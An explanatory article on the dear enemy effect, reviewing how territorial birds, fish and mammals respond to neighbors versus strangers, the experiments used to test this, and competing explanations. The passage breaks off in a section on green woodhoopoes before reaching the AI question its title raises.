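# The dear enemy effect: why territorial animals fight familiar neighbors less than strangers, and whether AI systems would do the same

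## What the dear enemy effect is and how common it is

The dear enemy effect is the tendency of territorial animals to react less strongly to the established owners of neighboring territories than to members of their own species from further away. Biologists have described it in mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and invertebrates, but it is not universal. Some species react more strongly to neighbors, and in others experiments have found no difference. The effect interests biologists mainly because patrolling, displaying and chasing take time and energy, and a fight can injure both sides. An animal that could safely put less effort into defending against some of its rivals would have more time and energy for feeding and breeding.

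A recent experiment on coal tits, a small songbird, shows how researchers typically test for the dear enemy effect. In *Vocal Complexity Constrains the Dear Enemy Effect*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 20 males nesting in boxes in a forest reserve in northwestern China. Each male heard two two-minute recordings from a loudspeaker, at least 20 minutes apart and in random order. One was the song of a male nesting 20 to 100 meters away, and the other was the song of a male from more than 5 kilometers away. Nineteen of the 20 males flew to within 5 meters of the nest box or the speaker when they heard the stranger, and 16 did so when they heard the neighbor. Males that responded came about 0.4 meters closer to the speaker and made roughly one and a half times as many flights when they heard the stranger. They also stayed near the nest somewhat longer, but that difference could be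 due to chance. These comparisons probably understate the gap, because they leave out males that did not respond, and more males failed to respond to the neighbor than to the stranger.

### Terms

A *territory holder* is an animal, pair or group that defends an area against others of its species. Its *neighbors* are the holders of adjoining territories. A *stranger* is an animal of the same species that shares no boundary with it, whether or not the stranger holds a territory elsewhere. A *floater* has no territory and may be looking for one to take.

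Calling floaters *strangers* is a little awkward. The term here means animals that share no boundary with the owner, but owners may know a floater well if it has spent weeks around the same few territories. *Dominance and Territoriality*, a conference paper on birds, therefore classes floaters as familiar animals without territories and notes that in many species owners treat them differently from both neighbors and strangers. The strangers in experiments are often territory holders themselves. All of Zhao and colleagues' recordings, for example, came from males with active nests. A coal tit that hears an unknown song presumably cannot tell whether the singer owns a nest 5 kilometers away or has none and wants to take this one.

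The British ornithologist James Fisher named the effect in 1954, in an essay on the social life of birds. Christensen and Radford (2018), in *Dear enemies or nasty neighbors?*, define it as a relatively stronger defensive response to intrusions by strangers than by neighbors. The reverse, a stronger response to neighbors, is the *nasty neighbor effect*. Both definitions compare two responses. If *R* is whatever the researcher has measured, such as flights per minute or seconds spent near the speaker, then the quantity of interest is

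D = R(stranger) − R(neighbor)

and the dear enemy effect is the case where D is above zero.

An animal that shows the dear enemy effect can still respond strongly to a neighbor, and may well attack it. Four out of five coal tits came out to confront a neighbor's song. In *Feeling Disconnected*, a study of threespine sticklebacks, a small fish, nesting males spent on average 30 seconds facing an empty cage, 62 seconds facing a caged neighbor and 74 seconds facing a caged stranger. The average was 32 seconds higher for a neighbor than for an empty cage, but only 12 seconds higher for a stranger than for a neighbor. That 12-second difference is modest beside the standard errors of 7 and 9 seconds on the two averages.

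D can also be the same whether a male holds back against neighbors or overreacts to strangers. Telling these apart requires a baseline like the empty cage, which many experiments lack.

### How researchers test for it

Researchers studying birds mostly use *playback experiments*, in which they broadcast a recorded song or call to imitate an intruder. With mammals, they often place scent at a territory boundary instead. These methods are very useful because the stimulus stays the same whatever the territory holder does, and the animal is tested in its own territory. However, it is difficult to decide which responses count as aggression.

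In *Neighbour–stranger discrimination in an African wood dove inhabiting equatorial rainforest*, Niśkiewicz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) played songs to 19 male blue-headed wood-doves in Ghana. Each male heard a neighbor's song once and the song of a male from more than 2 kilometers away once. The doves flew toward the stranger's song sooner, came closer and stayed longer, but they sang about as many songs in reply to each. Males of this species take up a special posture to sing, their songs are long, and they don't sing while flying, so a male that flies straight to the loudspeaker has little time left to sing. A male that keeps singing from its perch is asserting ownership without escalating. Song output can therefore fall as aggression rises, and a researcher who had counted only songs would have concluded that these doves treat neighbors and strangers alike.

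Scent tests have a similar problem, since an animal that lingers over a scent may only be gathering information. Eurasian beavers sniffed two kinds of scent, castoreum and anal gland secretion, for longer when it came from a stranger than from a neighbor. But when it came to pawing, marking over the scent or rearing up on the scent mound, they responded differently to strangers and neighbors only if the scent was castoreum. *Size matters*, a study of African wild dogs, points out that in the wild an animal often finds a mark long after another has left it, so researchers know much more about the animals that leave marks than about those that find them.

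A weak response to a neighbor might also be habituation, in which an animal responds less to anything that keeps happening. Reichert, Crane and colleagues (2021) tested for this in great tits in *No reproductive fitness benefits of dear enemy behaviour in a territorial songbird*. They repeatedly played one male's song from beside a territory, as if a new neighbor were settling in, and the owners approached and sang less over time. Then the researchers switched to a stranger's song. If an owner had come to treat the first singer as a neighbor, rather than losing interest in song generally, it should have responded more strongly again. Only some of the males did, so an average for a species can hide individuals that show no effect.

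Playback samples are usually small, so a finding of "no difference" is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues also tested 23 green-backed tits, a related species with simpler and more uniform songs. Six males responded to the stranger and none to the neighbor. They concluded that the species does not discriminate, because their statistical model found no effect of song type (p = 0.915). But this kind of model gives unreliable estimates when one of the two conditions contains no responses, and its estimate of 30.78 with a standard error of 287.49 is a sign of that problem. A simpler calculation suggests that the birds do discriminate. If they treated the two songs alike, each of those six males would have been as likely to answer only the neighbor as only the stranger, and all six would have answered the same song about 3 percent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32). By the same measure, the coal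 tits' yes-or-no result is weaker, because it depends on a net difference of three birds. The evidence for a dear enemy effect in that species comes from the flights and approach distances. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the green-backed tits may have been poorly motivated, since the experiment included no stimulus certain to provoke them.

Christensen and Radford note that when a species defends territories in groups, some members may respond more to neighbors and others more to strangers, which makes the group as a whole appear to respond equally to both.

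In a *staged intrusion*, the researcher puts a live rival into the territory, which is less artificial than using a loudspeaker, and counts displays, chases and bites. However, the intruder's own behavior can affect how the resident responds. Aires, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Dear Enemies Elicit Lower Androgen Responses to Territorial Challenges than Unfamiliar Intruders*, let 15 male Mozambique tilapia settle for about a week in tanks where each could see one other male through a transparent partition. On each of the next four days, they put that neighbor into the resident's side for ten minutes and, at another time of day, a male the resident had never seen. Residents displayed sooner and longer at strangers than at neighbors, and attacked strangers more often. But fights in which the two fish gripped each other by the jaws and pushed were longer and more frequent with neighbors.

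So the same fish in the same tanks showed a dear enemy effect on some measures and its opposite on another. Aires and colleagues suspect the intruders. A neighbor that already knew the resident may have behaved more boldly than a newcomer in an unfamiliar tank. For displays and attacks they could correct for this by using the resident's share of the total,

resident's acts / (resident's acts + intruder's acts)

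which stays at one half if both fish simply become twice as aggressive. No such correction is possible for a jaw-lock, because it takes two fish. The difference between neighbors and strangers also came and went. On the third day it was absent from every measure, perhaps because a neighbor that keeps turning up on the wrong side of the partition no longer behaves like a neighbor. That is a general worry about staged intrusions. A real neighbor spends most of its time on its own land, and the experiment makes it a trespasser.

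In a *neutral arena* test, the researcher puts two animals in an enclosure that belongs to neither and counts threats, chases and bites. This removes the advantage of ownership and any clue the animals might take from where they meet, so any remaining difference must come from who the opponent is. Male collared lizards are more aggressive to strangers than to neighbors both on their own territories and in a neutral arena. But because the arena contains no territory to defend, it measures how two animals get on rather than how one of them defends its land. Confinement may also force a fight that either animal would have walked away from outdoors. One-on-one meetings also suit some species better than others. They suit striped mice, which forage alone and so meet rivals one at a time, as Schradin, Schneider and colleagues point out in *The nasty neighbour in the striped mouse*. They would be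 unusual for animals that confront their rivals in groups.

Some evidence is observational. Menja von Schmalensee and colleagues followed American mink in Iceland, 66 of them tagged, between 1996 and 2007. Mink live alone and have a reputation for ferocity, and the observers saw unrelated mink together only 50 times. According to the University of Iceland's account, *Can mink be friendly*, friendly or neutral meetings were more likely between tagged animals with territories in the study area, and aggression was more common when at least one animal was an untagged stranger. These mink met naturally, without the loudspeakers or glass partitions used in experiments, but nobody controlled which animals met, and an untagged mink could have been a neighbor that the researchers never caught.

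### How common it is

The broadest count is a meta-analysis, a study that converts the results of many others to a common scale and analyzes them together. In *Stranger danger*, Werba, Stuckert and colleagues (2022) assembled 138 studies of 105 species from eight taxonomic classes (a class is a large division such as birds or mammals). They searched ScienceDirect for "dear enemy", which returned 221 papers, then searched Google Scholar, adding both spellings of "neighbor". They kept only studies whose abstracts mentioned the dear enemy hypothesis, discrimination between neighbors and strangers, or nasty neighbors. The studies also had to test directly how individuals respond to intruders of their own species and give a measure of variance, which is needed to judge how precise a result is. They asked the original researchers for missing numbers and read other values off published graphs.

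Werba and colleagues found that the effect is common. That is probably right, but their rules for selecting studies affect how far the finding can be trusted. A search built around the phrase "dear enemy" favors studies that were looking for the effect, because biologists who saw no difference between neighbors and strangers had less reason to use the phrase. The focus on individual responses may also have reduced the number of species in the sample that defend territories as groups, and Christensen and Radford report a suggestion in the literature that the nasty neighbor effect predominates in those species. Researchers on animal behavior also study vertebrates far more than invertebrates, so an average over published studies does not represent animals as a whole.

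Werba and colleagues then tested whether the effect varied with the location of the intrusion, the test setting (field, laboratory or neutral arena), the sex and breeding status of the territory holder, the type of territory, the kind of stimulus and the taxonomic group. Taxonomic class and breeding status stood out. Breeding status may matter because a neighbor that isn't trying to take a male's land may still mate with his partner. In *Enemies are not always dear*, Moser-Purdy, MacDougall-Shackleton and Mennill found that male song sparrows were less aggressive toward neighbors than toward strangers before and after their mate's fertile period, but not during it. The correlation with taxonomic class is harder to interpret. Researchers play songs to birds and put fish in tanks, so a difference between classes could partly be a difference between methods.

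How researchers measured aggression also influenced how likely they were to find a dear enemy effect. This is unsurprising, given that the doves stopped singing in order to attack and the tilapia displayed at strangers but wrestled with neighbors. A count of species with and without the effect therefore partly reflects which behaviors researchers chose to measure.

Another problem with such a tally is that a species can belong in more than one column. Von Schmalensee and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of mammals, covering 48 species, and several of those species showed the dear enemy effect in some circumstances and the nasty neighbor effect in others. Asking how common the effect is therefore means asking in which situations it occurs, at least as much as in which species.

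### Four explanations and an early attempt to choose between them

Biologists have proposed four main reasons why animals fight neighbors less than strangers. Under the *threat hypothesis*, animals match their defense to what an intruder could take, and a neighbor usually wants less than a stranger because it already has a territory. Under the *familiarity hypothesis*, animals fight partly to learn about their opponents, and neighbors have little left to learn about each other. *Familiarity mediated by body size predicts intraspecific aggression in farming damselfishes* describes this hypothesis. The third explanation is retaliation, in which each neighbor holds back as long as the other does and answers aggression with aggression. Akçay, Wood and colleagues (2009) examined this in song sparrows in *Good neighbour, bad neighbour*. Finally, a settled neighbor may be worth keeping because its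 replacement would bring a new round of fighting over the boundary.

In an ordinary playback experiment, all four explanations predict the same result. A neighbor is less of a threat than a stranger, but it is also better known, has usually kept to its side of the boundary so far, and would be a nuisance to replace. Playing a stranger's song instead of the neighbor's changes all four factors at once. This is a large part of why Werba and colleagues concluded from 138 studies that current knowledge cannot disentangle the competing explanations. More experiments of the same design would make the estimate of D more precise but would do little to separate the explanations. A case where they predict different responses would help, such as a neighbor that is both familiar and dangerous.

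Temeles (1994), in *The role of neighbours in territorial systems*, reviewed existing studies to compare the dear enemy effect on two kinds of territory. On a multipurpose breeding territory, the owner feeds, mates and raises young in the same place. A neighbor with its own breeding territory already has most of what it needs, while a stranger may have nothing. A feeding territory holds only food, and a neighbor can always use more food. Neighbors on feeding territories still meet repeatedly, so if familiarity alone produced restraint, the effect should appear on both kinds of territory. Instead, it tended to be present on breeding territories and absent on feeding territories. In birds that nest in colonies, whether owners reacted less to neighbors than to strangers depended on the distance between the nearest nests. Temeles concluded that the evidence supports explanations based on threat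 rather than familiarity.

The comparison is clever but has weak points. Some feeding territories last only as long as the food does, so their owners may have had less time to get to know each other, and the familiarity hypothesis would then also predict a weaker effect on those territories. The two kinds of territory also tend to come from different species at different times of year, so they differ in other ways that a review cannot control for. Most of the species that Temeles covered defend territories alone or in pairs, as Christensen and Radford note, so the conclusion may not carry over to groups. Nearly three decades later, Werba and colleagues included territory type among the factors in a formal analysis, but the correlates they single out are taxonomic class and breeding status. This doesn't necessarily count against Temeles, because an animal on a pure feeding territory is usually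 not breeding there, so breeding status could reflect much of the same contrast.

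## How territory holders recognize a neighbor

All four explanations assume that an owner can tell its neighbors from other animals, but some require finer distinctions than others. An owner only has to sort intruders into more and less dangerous to save effort on rivals that pose little threat. It has to recognize individual neighbors if it is to retaliate against one for trespassing without becoming aggressive toward the rest. The explanations that could apply to a species therefore depend on what it can recognize.

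*Individual vocal recognition across taxa* (Carlson, Kelly and Couzin, 2020) distinguishes recognition, a mental process researchers cannot measure directly, from discrimination, a visible difference in how an animal responds. An animal that responds differently to two songs must be able to tell them apart, but one that responds to both in the same way may also hear the difference and have no reason to act on it.

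### What an owner might know

The least demanding ability is telling familiar songs from unfamiliar ones. An owner only needs to remember which songs it has heard often, and habituation could be enough for that. In *Individual recognition by song in white-throated sparrows*, males' responses to their neighbors' songs declined steadily over six weeks, while their responses to strangers' songs did not change. Playing a neighbor's song four times within an hour did not cause this decline. But the birds needed to hear a song only once or twice to respond to it as a neighbor's or a stranger's.

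An owner may also tell members of a local group from outsiders by a trait the whole group shares, such as a dialect. This lets it classify an animal it has never met.

Telling individuals apart is harder, because the owner has to connect a particular song with a particular singer. Carlson and colleagues distinguish between picking out one individual from all others, which neighbor-stranger experiments usually show, and telling several individuals apart. An owner with four neighbors may need to tell all four apart.

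An ordinary playback experiment cannot show which of these abilities an animal is using, because the neighbor's song differs from the stranger's in several ways at once. The neighbor's song is familiar, is usually in the local dialect, and belongs to a particular male.

### The boundary-swap test

Falls and Brooks got around this problem in 1975 by playing white-throated sparrows the same neighbor's song from several places. Lovell (2003) used a simpler version of their test in *Neighbor-stranger Discrimination and Individual Recognition By Song in Alder Flycatchers (Empidonax alnorum)*. Alder flycatchers are small North American birds, and each male has a single short song, usually written "fee-bee-o", that he does not have to learn.

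Lovell first mapped a male's territory and recorded the neighbor on one side. A loudspeaker within five meters of their shared boundary then played that neighbor's song every five seconds for three minutes, while two observers followed the male's movements and calls. On another day, the speaker played the same recording from the opposite side of the territory, where the neighbor would not normally be. Lovell varied which side came first. Ten males heard a neighbor's song and ten heard a stranger's. Lovell included the stranger's song to check that males do not simply defend one side harder than the other.

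| | Neighbor's song, shared boundary | Neighbor's song, opposite boundary | Stranger's song, shared boundary | Stranger's song, opposite boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if only familiarity matters | weak | weak | strong | strong |
| Expected if only place matters | weak | strong | weak | strong |
| Expected if the pairing of song and place matters | weak | strong | strong | strong |
| Average time within 10 m of the speaker (Lovell) | 9.6 s | 98.2 s | 94.1 s | 92.4 s |

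On average, male flycatchers responded to a neighbor's song at the wrong boundary about as strongly as to a stranger's. This is consistent with their linking each neighbor's song to a place, because males that knew the song only as a familiar sound would have tolerated it at either boundary. The strong response makes sense, since a neighbor would normally sing at the wrong boundary only if he were moving, expanding or trying to take over.

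The tenfold difference is probably an overestimate, however. Individual times ranged from zero to 396 seconds, and in an earlier experiment with 26 males, Lovell found that a neighbor's song at the shared boundary kept them near the speaker for an average of 86 seconds, compared with 10 in the later one. The direction of the result is better supported than its size, since nine of 11 earlier studies that compared two speaker positions found a stronger response to the displaced neighbor. Skylarks show the same pattern. Briefer, Aubin and Rybak (2009), in *Response to displaced neighbours in a territorial songbird with a large repertoire*, found that males responded less to neighbors than to strangers at the shared boundary, but similarly to both at the opposite one.

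Some biologists doubt that the test shows individual recognition. Lovell reports objections from two pairs of researchers, one studying bullfrogs and the other lizards. They argue that if an owner needs the location to identify its neighbor, a neighbor in the wrong place may seem like a stranger. Lovell answers that responding to a specific song at a specific place is itself a form of individual recognition. That may settle the definition, but an attack on a displaced neighbor still doesn't show whether the owner recognized it. The owner may have taken the neighbor for a stranger, or it may have recognized the neighbor and attacked because it knew the neighbor had broken a truce.

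Other experiments have tried to remove location as a cue. *Black-capped chickadees, Poecile atricapillus, use individually distinctive songs to discriminate between conspecifics* describes playbacks to 45 territorial males. The males sang more and stayed longer near the loudspeaker when they heard two different males than when they heard two recordings of the same male. So chickadees can tell two singers apart by song alone, although this doesn't show that they remember who either singer is. Carlson and colleagues also list an experiment in which bullfrogs responded less to a neighbor's call than to a stranger's, wherever the neighbor's call came from. The bullfrogs didn't need location to tell the calls apart, but a frog that only sorted calls into familiar and unfamiliar would behave the same way.

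### A dialect as a password

Skylarks breed in groups of adjoining territories, often a few kilometers from the next group. All the males in a group share certain sequences of syllables in their songs, which form a local dialect. Briefer, Rybak and Aubin (2010), in *Are Unfamiliar Neighbours Considered to Be Dear-Enemies?*, used these dialects to separate familiarity with a singer from familiarity with a dialect.

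Briefer and colleagues tested 17 males from two groups near Paris. Each male heard 90 seconds of song from an adjacent neighbor, from a male two or three territories further along on the same side, and from a stranger in another group about 7 kilometers away on average. The researchers call the second male a *distant neighbor*, but he shares no boundary with the subject and so counts as a stranger in the sense used here. His territory was about 350 meters away on average, measured from center to center. The researchers played all three songs from the same spot, about 5 meters inside the subject's territory on the side he shared with the adjacent neighbor. They played the songs in random order on the same day, at least five minutes apart, and combined each male's movements and time near the speaker into one score.

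Males responded more strongly to strangers than to adjacent neighbors (p = 0.0009) or distant neighbors (p = 0.031). The difference between their responses to the two kinds of neighbor could have been due to chance (p = 0.36).

The males seem to have recognized their distant neighbors' dialect rather than the individual birds. Seven of the males whose songs were compared shared about as many syllables and sequences with distant neighbors as with adjacent ones, but no sequences with strangers. They probably hadn't heard their distant neighbors often enough to know them individually. When Briefer and colleagues broadcast skylark song across open land and recorded it at increasing distances, the recordings were already badly degraded at 100 meters and indistinguishable from background noise beyond 200 meters.

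This is good evidence that skylarks respond to the dialect, but it doesn't show that they treat all members of the group alike. They responded somewhat more strongly to distant neighbors than to adjacent ones, as one would expect if familiarity with the singer also mattered, and 17 birds are too few to rule that out. The sound test may also underestimate how far the songs carry, because the loudspeaker stood only 2 meters above the ground and skylarks often sing high in the air.

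An earlier experiment by the same group is more convincing because its singers really were unfamiliar. The researchers inserted shared sequences from the local dialect into strangers' songs. Males responded much less aggressively to these altered songs than to ordinary strangers' songs, and about as aggressively as they did to an adjacent neighbor's. Briefer and colleagues compare the dialect to a password.

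Territory owners do not always tolerate a male that sings the local dialect, though. In the 2009 boundary-swap test, adjacent neighbors presumably sang in the local dialect too, yet males treated them like strangers when their songs came from the opposite boundary. Perhaps an owner knows where his adjacent neighbor belongs and notices when that neighbor is in the wrong place, but has no such expectation about a distant neighbor he hardly knows. The distant neighbor's song also came from roughly the right direction, only closer than usual.

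Skylarks may be unusual in tolerating distant neighbors. Briefer and colleagues note that song sparrows and ortolan buntings react strongly to males from further away, even those that share their dialect. The researchers suggest that skylark dialects are so distinct because farming and building have broken up the birds' habitat. In continuous habitat, skylarks share less of their song with their neighbors and have no clear local dialects.

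### Does complex song hinder recognition?

A male skylark uses about 340 different syllables on average. Biologists once expected species with such large repertoires to be poor at recognizing neighbors. *Strong Neighbor-Stranger Discrimination in Song Sparrows* (Stoddard, Beecher and colleagues, 1990) sets out their reasons. A listener has more songs to learn and hears each one less often. The songs of different males should also become more alike on average as each male adds songs, if the population's overall range of songs stays the same.

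Song sparrows were the main evidence for this idea. Most males sing between 6 and 12 song types, and three earlier studies had found that they discriminated weakly or not at all between neighbors and strangers. Stoddard and colleagues suspected that this was because all three studies had put the loudspeaker inside the subject's territory, where a neighbor is an intruder too. They put two speakers 30 meters apart just outside the territory, and played one of a neighbor's song types through one and one of a stranger's through the other. All eight males spent most of their time near the stranger's speaker.

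A follow-up the next year showed another way researchers can miss recognition. Males whose boundaries had been stable for 60 days responded differently to neighbors and strangers. Males whose boundaries had shifted in the previous 15 days did not, although both groups had lived beside their neighbors for more than two months. It seems likely that these males still knew their neighbors' songs but no longer trusted their neighbors.

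Moser-Purdy and Mennill tested whether large repertoires hinder discrimination between neighbors and strangers in the red-eyed vireo, whose males sing about 50 songs each. The 21 males in their analysis approached a stranger's song faster and more closely than a neighbor's, and stayed longer. Neighboring vireos share few songs, so a large repertoire may help a listener by giving it more songs that only one male sings. Moser-Purdy and Mennill then compared published results for 34 songbird species, accounting for how closely the species are related, and found no evidence that large repertoires hinder discrimination.

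Zhao and colleagues gave their 2026 study of tits a title, *Vocal Complexity Constrains the Dear Enemy Effect*, that seems to contradict this. In fact they agree about large repertoires. The coal tits, which discriminated, had the more complex songs, with an average of 4.45 syllable types per male against 1.95 in green-backed tits. What Zhao and colleagues propose is that very simple and uniform songs can make individuals hard to recognize. They measured uniformity by comparing every pair of males:

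J = syllable types both males use / syllable types at least one of them uses

J measures how much two males' syllable types overlap, from 0 if they share none to 1 if they use exactly the same ones. It averaged 0.17 in coal tits and 0.43 in green-backed tits, so green-backed tits sound more alike by this measure.

The comparison of 34 species provides much more evidence than the comparison of coal tits and green-backed tits. It can show whether discrimination tends to vary with repertoire size, although any faults in the original experiments, such as badly placed loudspeakers, would affect its results too. The two tit species may differ in many other ways, including how often their neighbors change, so comparing them cannot establish such a pattern. The evidence that green-backed tits fail to discriminate is also weak.

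J also misses differences between males that sing the same song type. Alder flycatchers each sing one version of the same song type, so J would be 1 for every pair if each song type counts as one unit. They still tell neighbors from strangers, and measurements of timing and pitch can identify individual males. The wood-doves that Niśkiewicz and colleagues tested also have simple, unlearned songs, but the pattern of notes within each phrase differs from male to male. Zhao and colleagues accept that a small repertoire alone does not prevent recognition. Their explanation therefore depends on green-backed tits lacking these finer differences or not using them, and the researchers did not have enough recordings to check.

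### Missing and forged identities

A territory owner that does not recognize a rival's song may ignore him instead of treating him as a stranger. A few male rufous-sided towhees sing songs that resemble those of another species, the Carolina wren. Richards played recordings of one such male to that male's neighbors and to towhees from elsewhere. The neighbors responded strongly, while the others hardly reacted, presumably because they mistook the song for a wren's. Habituation alone cannot explain this, because it should have made the neighbors respond less. The neighbors must have learned that this odd song belonged to a towhee.

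A small change in a familiar voice can be enough to make a bullfrog aggressive again. The biologist Mark Bee played computer-generated calls on a pond until the territorial males got used to them, then changed the pitch. The frogs immediately turned toward the speaker, called aggressively again and approached, Bee told a radio program by the science society AAAS (2005). Larger bullfrogs have deeper voices, so pitch also roughly indicates how formidable a rival is.

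A newcomer could also gain by sounding like a neighbor, which biologists call deceptive mimicry. The skylark experiments show that this could work in principle, since a stranger's song provoked much less aggression after researchers added pieces of the local dialect. But copying would protect a newcomer only if owners were more aggressive toward foreign dialects than toward their own. *Male territorial aggression does not drive conformity to local vocal culture* notes that playback studies rarely find this, with the 2010 skylark study among the exceptions. Even among skylarks, imitating a particular neighbor might not help a newcomer that sang from the wrong side of the territory, because males treat even the real neighbor like a stranger when it sings from there.

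## Neighbors as the smaller threat

Under the threat hypothesis, an owner that can tell neighbors from strangers defends harder against whichever could take more from it. A neighbor that crosses the boundary may only want to mate with the owner's partner, while a floater, which has no territory of its own, may want both the territory and the partner. Christensen and Radford add that owners know where to expect a neighbor, whereas a stranger could turn up anywhere at any time. In some species, neighbors stand to gain more than strangers do, so the hypothesis predicts that owners will fight neighbors harder.

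### Adding up the possible losses

The hypothesis is easier to test as a sum. For each thing the owner could lose, multiply the chance *p* of losing it to a given intruder by its value *v* to the owner, then add the results:

expected loss = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

If a stranger's total is higher than a neighbor's, the owner should show a dear enemy effect.

In an example with invented numbers, a male songbird's territory is worth 100 to him, and his matings with his partner are worth 20 outside her fertile period. A neighbor has a 0.05 chance of taking the territory and a 0.1 chance of taking the matings, while a stranger's chances are 0.3 and 0.05. When the partner becomes fertile, the matings decide who fathers the brood, so their value rises to 60. The neighbor's chance of taking them rises to 0.5 because he lives close by and can slip in often.

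| | Expected loss to a neighbor | Expected loss to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the fertile period | 0.05 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 0.3 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 31 |
| In the fertile period | 0.05 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 | 0.3 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 = 33 |

The difference between stranger and neighbor shrinks from 24 to −2, so the dear enemy effect should almost vanish. The neighbor's total rises fivefold while the stranger's hardly changes, so the male should become more aggressive toward his neighbor rather than less aggressive toward strangers.

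The two totals are nearly tied only because of the particular numbers used here. With these chances, they are equal when the matings are worth about 56. If the matings are worth less, the male should still show a dear enemy effect, and if they are worth much more, he should fight his neighbor harder than a stranger. The hypothesis is therefore better at predicting which way the effect will shift than at predicting that it will disappear exactly.

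The stranger's 0.3 can reasonably be read as an average, because an unknown song could come from a floater or a settled male. If half of all unknown singers were floaters with a 0.6 chance of taking the territory, and the other half were settled males with no interest in it, the average would be 0.3. If so, the dear enemy effect should be stronger when there are more floaters, but this prediction has some problems, discussed below.

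Expected loss is also only a rough guide to how an animal should behave, since an attack is worth making only if it reduces the loss. Chasing a neighbor back over the boundary may do little good if he returns as soon as the owner leaves to feed. The owner might do better to stay close to his mate, a defense that a playback experiment could miss if it counts approaches to a loudspeaker.

### Song sparrows and the fertile period

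The song sparrow study mentioned earlier comes close to a real version of this example. In many bird species, when a male other than the female's social partner sires her offspring (extra-pair paternity), he is often a neighbor. Moser-Purdy and colleagues therefore predicted that males would respond more strongly to neighbors while their own mates were fertile.

Male birds in fields and marshes north of Kingston, Ontario, showed a dear enemy effect only when their mates were not fertile. In the springs of 2015 and 2016, researchers tested the same males repeatedly between pair formation and incubation. They placed a loudspeaker 10 meters inside each territory, on the side facing the neighbor whose song they were using. It played three minutes of song from that neighbor or from a stranger, then the other song after a 20-minute gap. Half of the birds heard the neighbor first. The analysis covered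 22 of the original 29 males, excluding two that never responded, three that never found a mate and two that moved their territories partway through.

This is hard to explain if familiarity is the only cause. The males had lived beside the same neighbors since early spring, so by the time their mates became fertile they knew those neighbors' songs better than at the first test. The effect should then have grown over the season, or at least held steady, but it disappeared and then came back.

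The effect's return also suggests that the playbacks themselves didn't cause its disappearance. Males repeatedly heard a neighbor's song from 10 meters inside their territory, which sounds like trespassing. If this had made them stop trusting that neighbor, the effect should not have come back. The speaker's position can't explain the change either, since it stayed the same all season for most birds. In the three cases where a boundary shifted, the researchers moved the speaker, by 5 meters on average, to keep it 10 meters from the edge.

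The result has other possible explanations. Researchers can't choose at random when a female becomes fertile, and much else changes at the same time. Neighbors may intrude more often during those days, and a male could be reacting to those intrusions without tracking his mate's condition. Or males may become more aggressive toward everyone when their mates are fertile, until they respond as strongly as they can to any song. They would then respond equally to neighbors and strangers even if strangers remained the greater threat. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the response to strangers also rises, which it should barely do if the invented example is roughly right. Finally, with only 22 males, a weak dear enemy effect could have persisted through the fertile period without showing up in the statistics.

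As in song sparrows, the dear enemy effect in great tits varies between breeding stages, according to *Male Great Tits (Parus major) adjust dear enemy effect expression* (Jin, Liang and colleagues, 2021).

### Skylarks and Carolina wrens through the year

In *When to be a dear enemy*, Briefer, Rybak and Aubin (2008) played neighbors' and strangers' songs to skylark territory owners in three periods of a breeding season. In the first period, the birds were settling and forming pairs. In the middle period, territories were stable. In the last, young birds were becoming independent and the area was more crowded. Males responded less to neighbors than to strangers only in the middle period.

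Both the familiarity and the threat hypotheses predict strong responses to neighbors at the start of the season, because birds that have just settled don't know each other well and are still competing for land. The absence of the effect at that point therefore doesn't help to choose between them. Its absence at the end of the season is more informative, because by then the neighbors had spent most of a breeding season side by side.

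According to *Extra-Pair Mating and Evolution of Cooperative Neighbourhoods*, a modeling study that discusses the skylark results, aggression toward neighbors fell in the middle of the season and rose again later, while aggression toward strangers did not fall. The invented example follows the same pattern, with nearly all the change in the neighbor's total.

It is less clear why a skylark's neighbor should become more dangerous late in the season. More young birds without territories should make strangers more of a threat, so by the reasoning about floaters above, the dear enemy effect should get stronger. Briefer and colleagues attribute its disappearance to crowding. They may be right, but crowding would have to increase the threat from settled neighbors at least as much as the threat from strangers. Their experiment did not measure how much land or how many matings males lost to either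 group.

The modeling study suggests a different reason for the peaceful middle of the season. About 20 percent of young skylarks are extra-pair offspring, so a male may have young in the nest next door. In the model, this gives males a reason to tolerate one another between fertilization and fledging, and to compete for mates and resources during the rest of the year. This explanation and the threat hypothesis, which treats extra-pair mating as something a neighbor can take from the owner, could both be true at different points in the season. But having young in a neighbor's nest can't explain all of the song sparrow results, because those males already tolerated their neighbors before their own mates became fertile, when there were probably few eggs in any nest nearby.

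Carolina wrens make a useful comparison because they don't leave in winter. *Seasonal Territoriality in the Carolina Wren, Thryothorus ludovicianus*, a 2006 master's thesis, describes them as permanent residents that keep the same partner for several years and defend territories all year. Christensen and Radford report that in an experiment Hyman published in 2005, the wrens showed a dear enemy effect in spring, when territories had been established for several months. In autumn, after an influx of new birds, they responded equally to neighbors and strangers.

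Christensen and Radford suggest that neighbors and strangers are about equally threatening to wrens in autumn. This is plausible, because a new neighbor that hasn't yet accepted a boundary may well want more land. But a new neighbor is also unfamiliar, so the familiarity hypothesis predicts the same result. The wren results are therefore weaker evidence about the cause than the song sparrow results. It would help to compare wrens' autumn responses to new neighbors with their responses to neighbors that have been there since spring. If owners became more aggressive toward old neighbors too, familiarity could not be the whole reason.

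### Woodhoopoes and the size of the loss

In the birds discussed so far, the threat from a neighbor depends largely on mating. Green woodhoopoes, African birds that live in groups, instead lose land to both neighbors and strangers, but for different lengths of time. Radford (2005), in *Group-specific vocal signatures and neighbour–stranger discrimination in the cooperatively breeding green woodhoopoe*, studied them in South Africa, where groups of two to 12 birds defend stretches of riverside forest year-round. The birds depend on tree holes, where the whole group roosts at night.

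Neighboring groups confront each other several times a day. All the adults in one group cackle together, the other group answers, and the exchange can last 45 minutes. If the intruders win, they feed on the losers' land and inspect the roost holes for up to an hour, then go home, and the boundary stays where it was. But in Kenya, groups from further away have taken territories permanently. In the formula, a neighbor that intrudes may be quite likely to win something, but the value of an hour's use of the land is small, while a stranger could take all of the land permanently.

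Radford tested 20 groups in three trials each, playing a single chorus per trial from a loudspeaker about 20 meters away. Each group heard neighbors from the usual boundary, the same neighbors from the opposite boundary, and strangers from at least three territories away. The trials were one to two weeks apart and in random order. Radford matched the strangers to the neighbors for group size and sex ratio, so the woodhoopoes had no reason to think either group was larger. Eighteen groups replied in all three trials.

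| | Neighbors, usual boundary | Neighbors, opposite boundary | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
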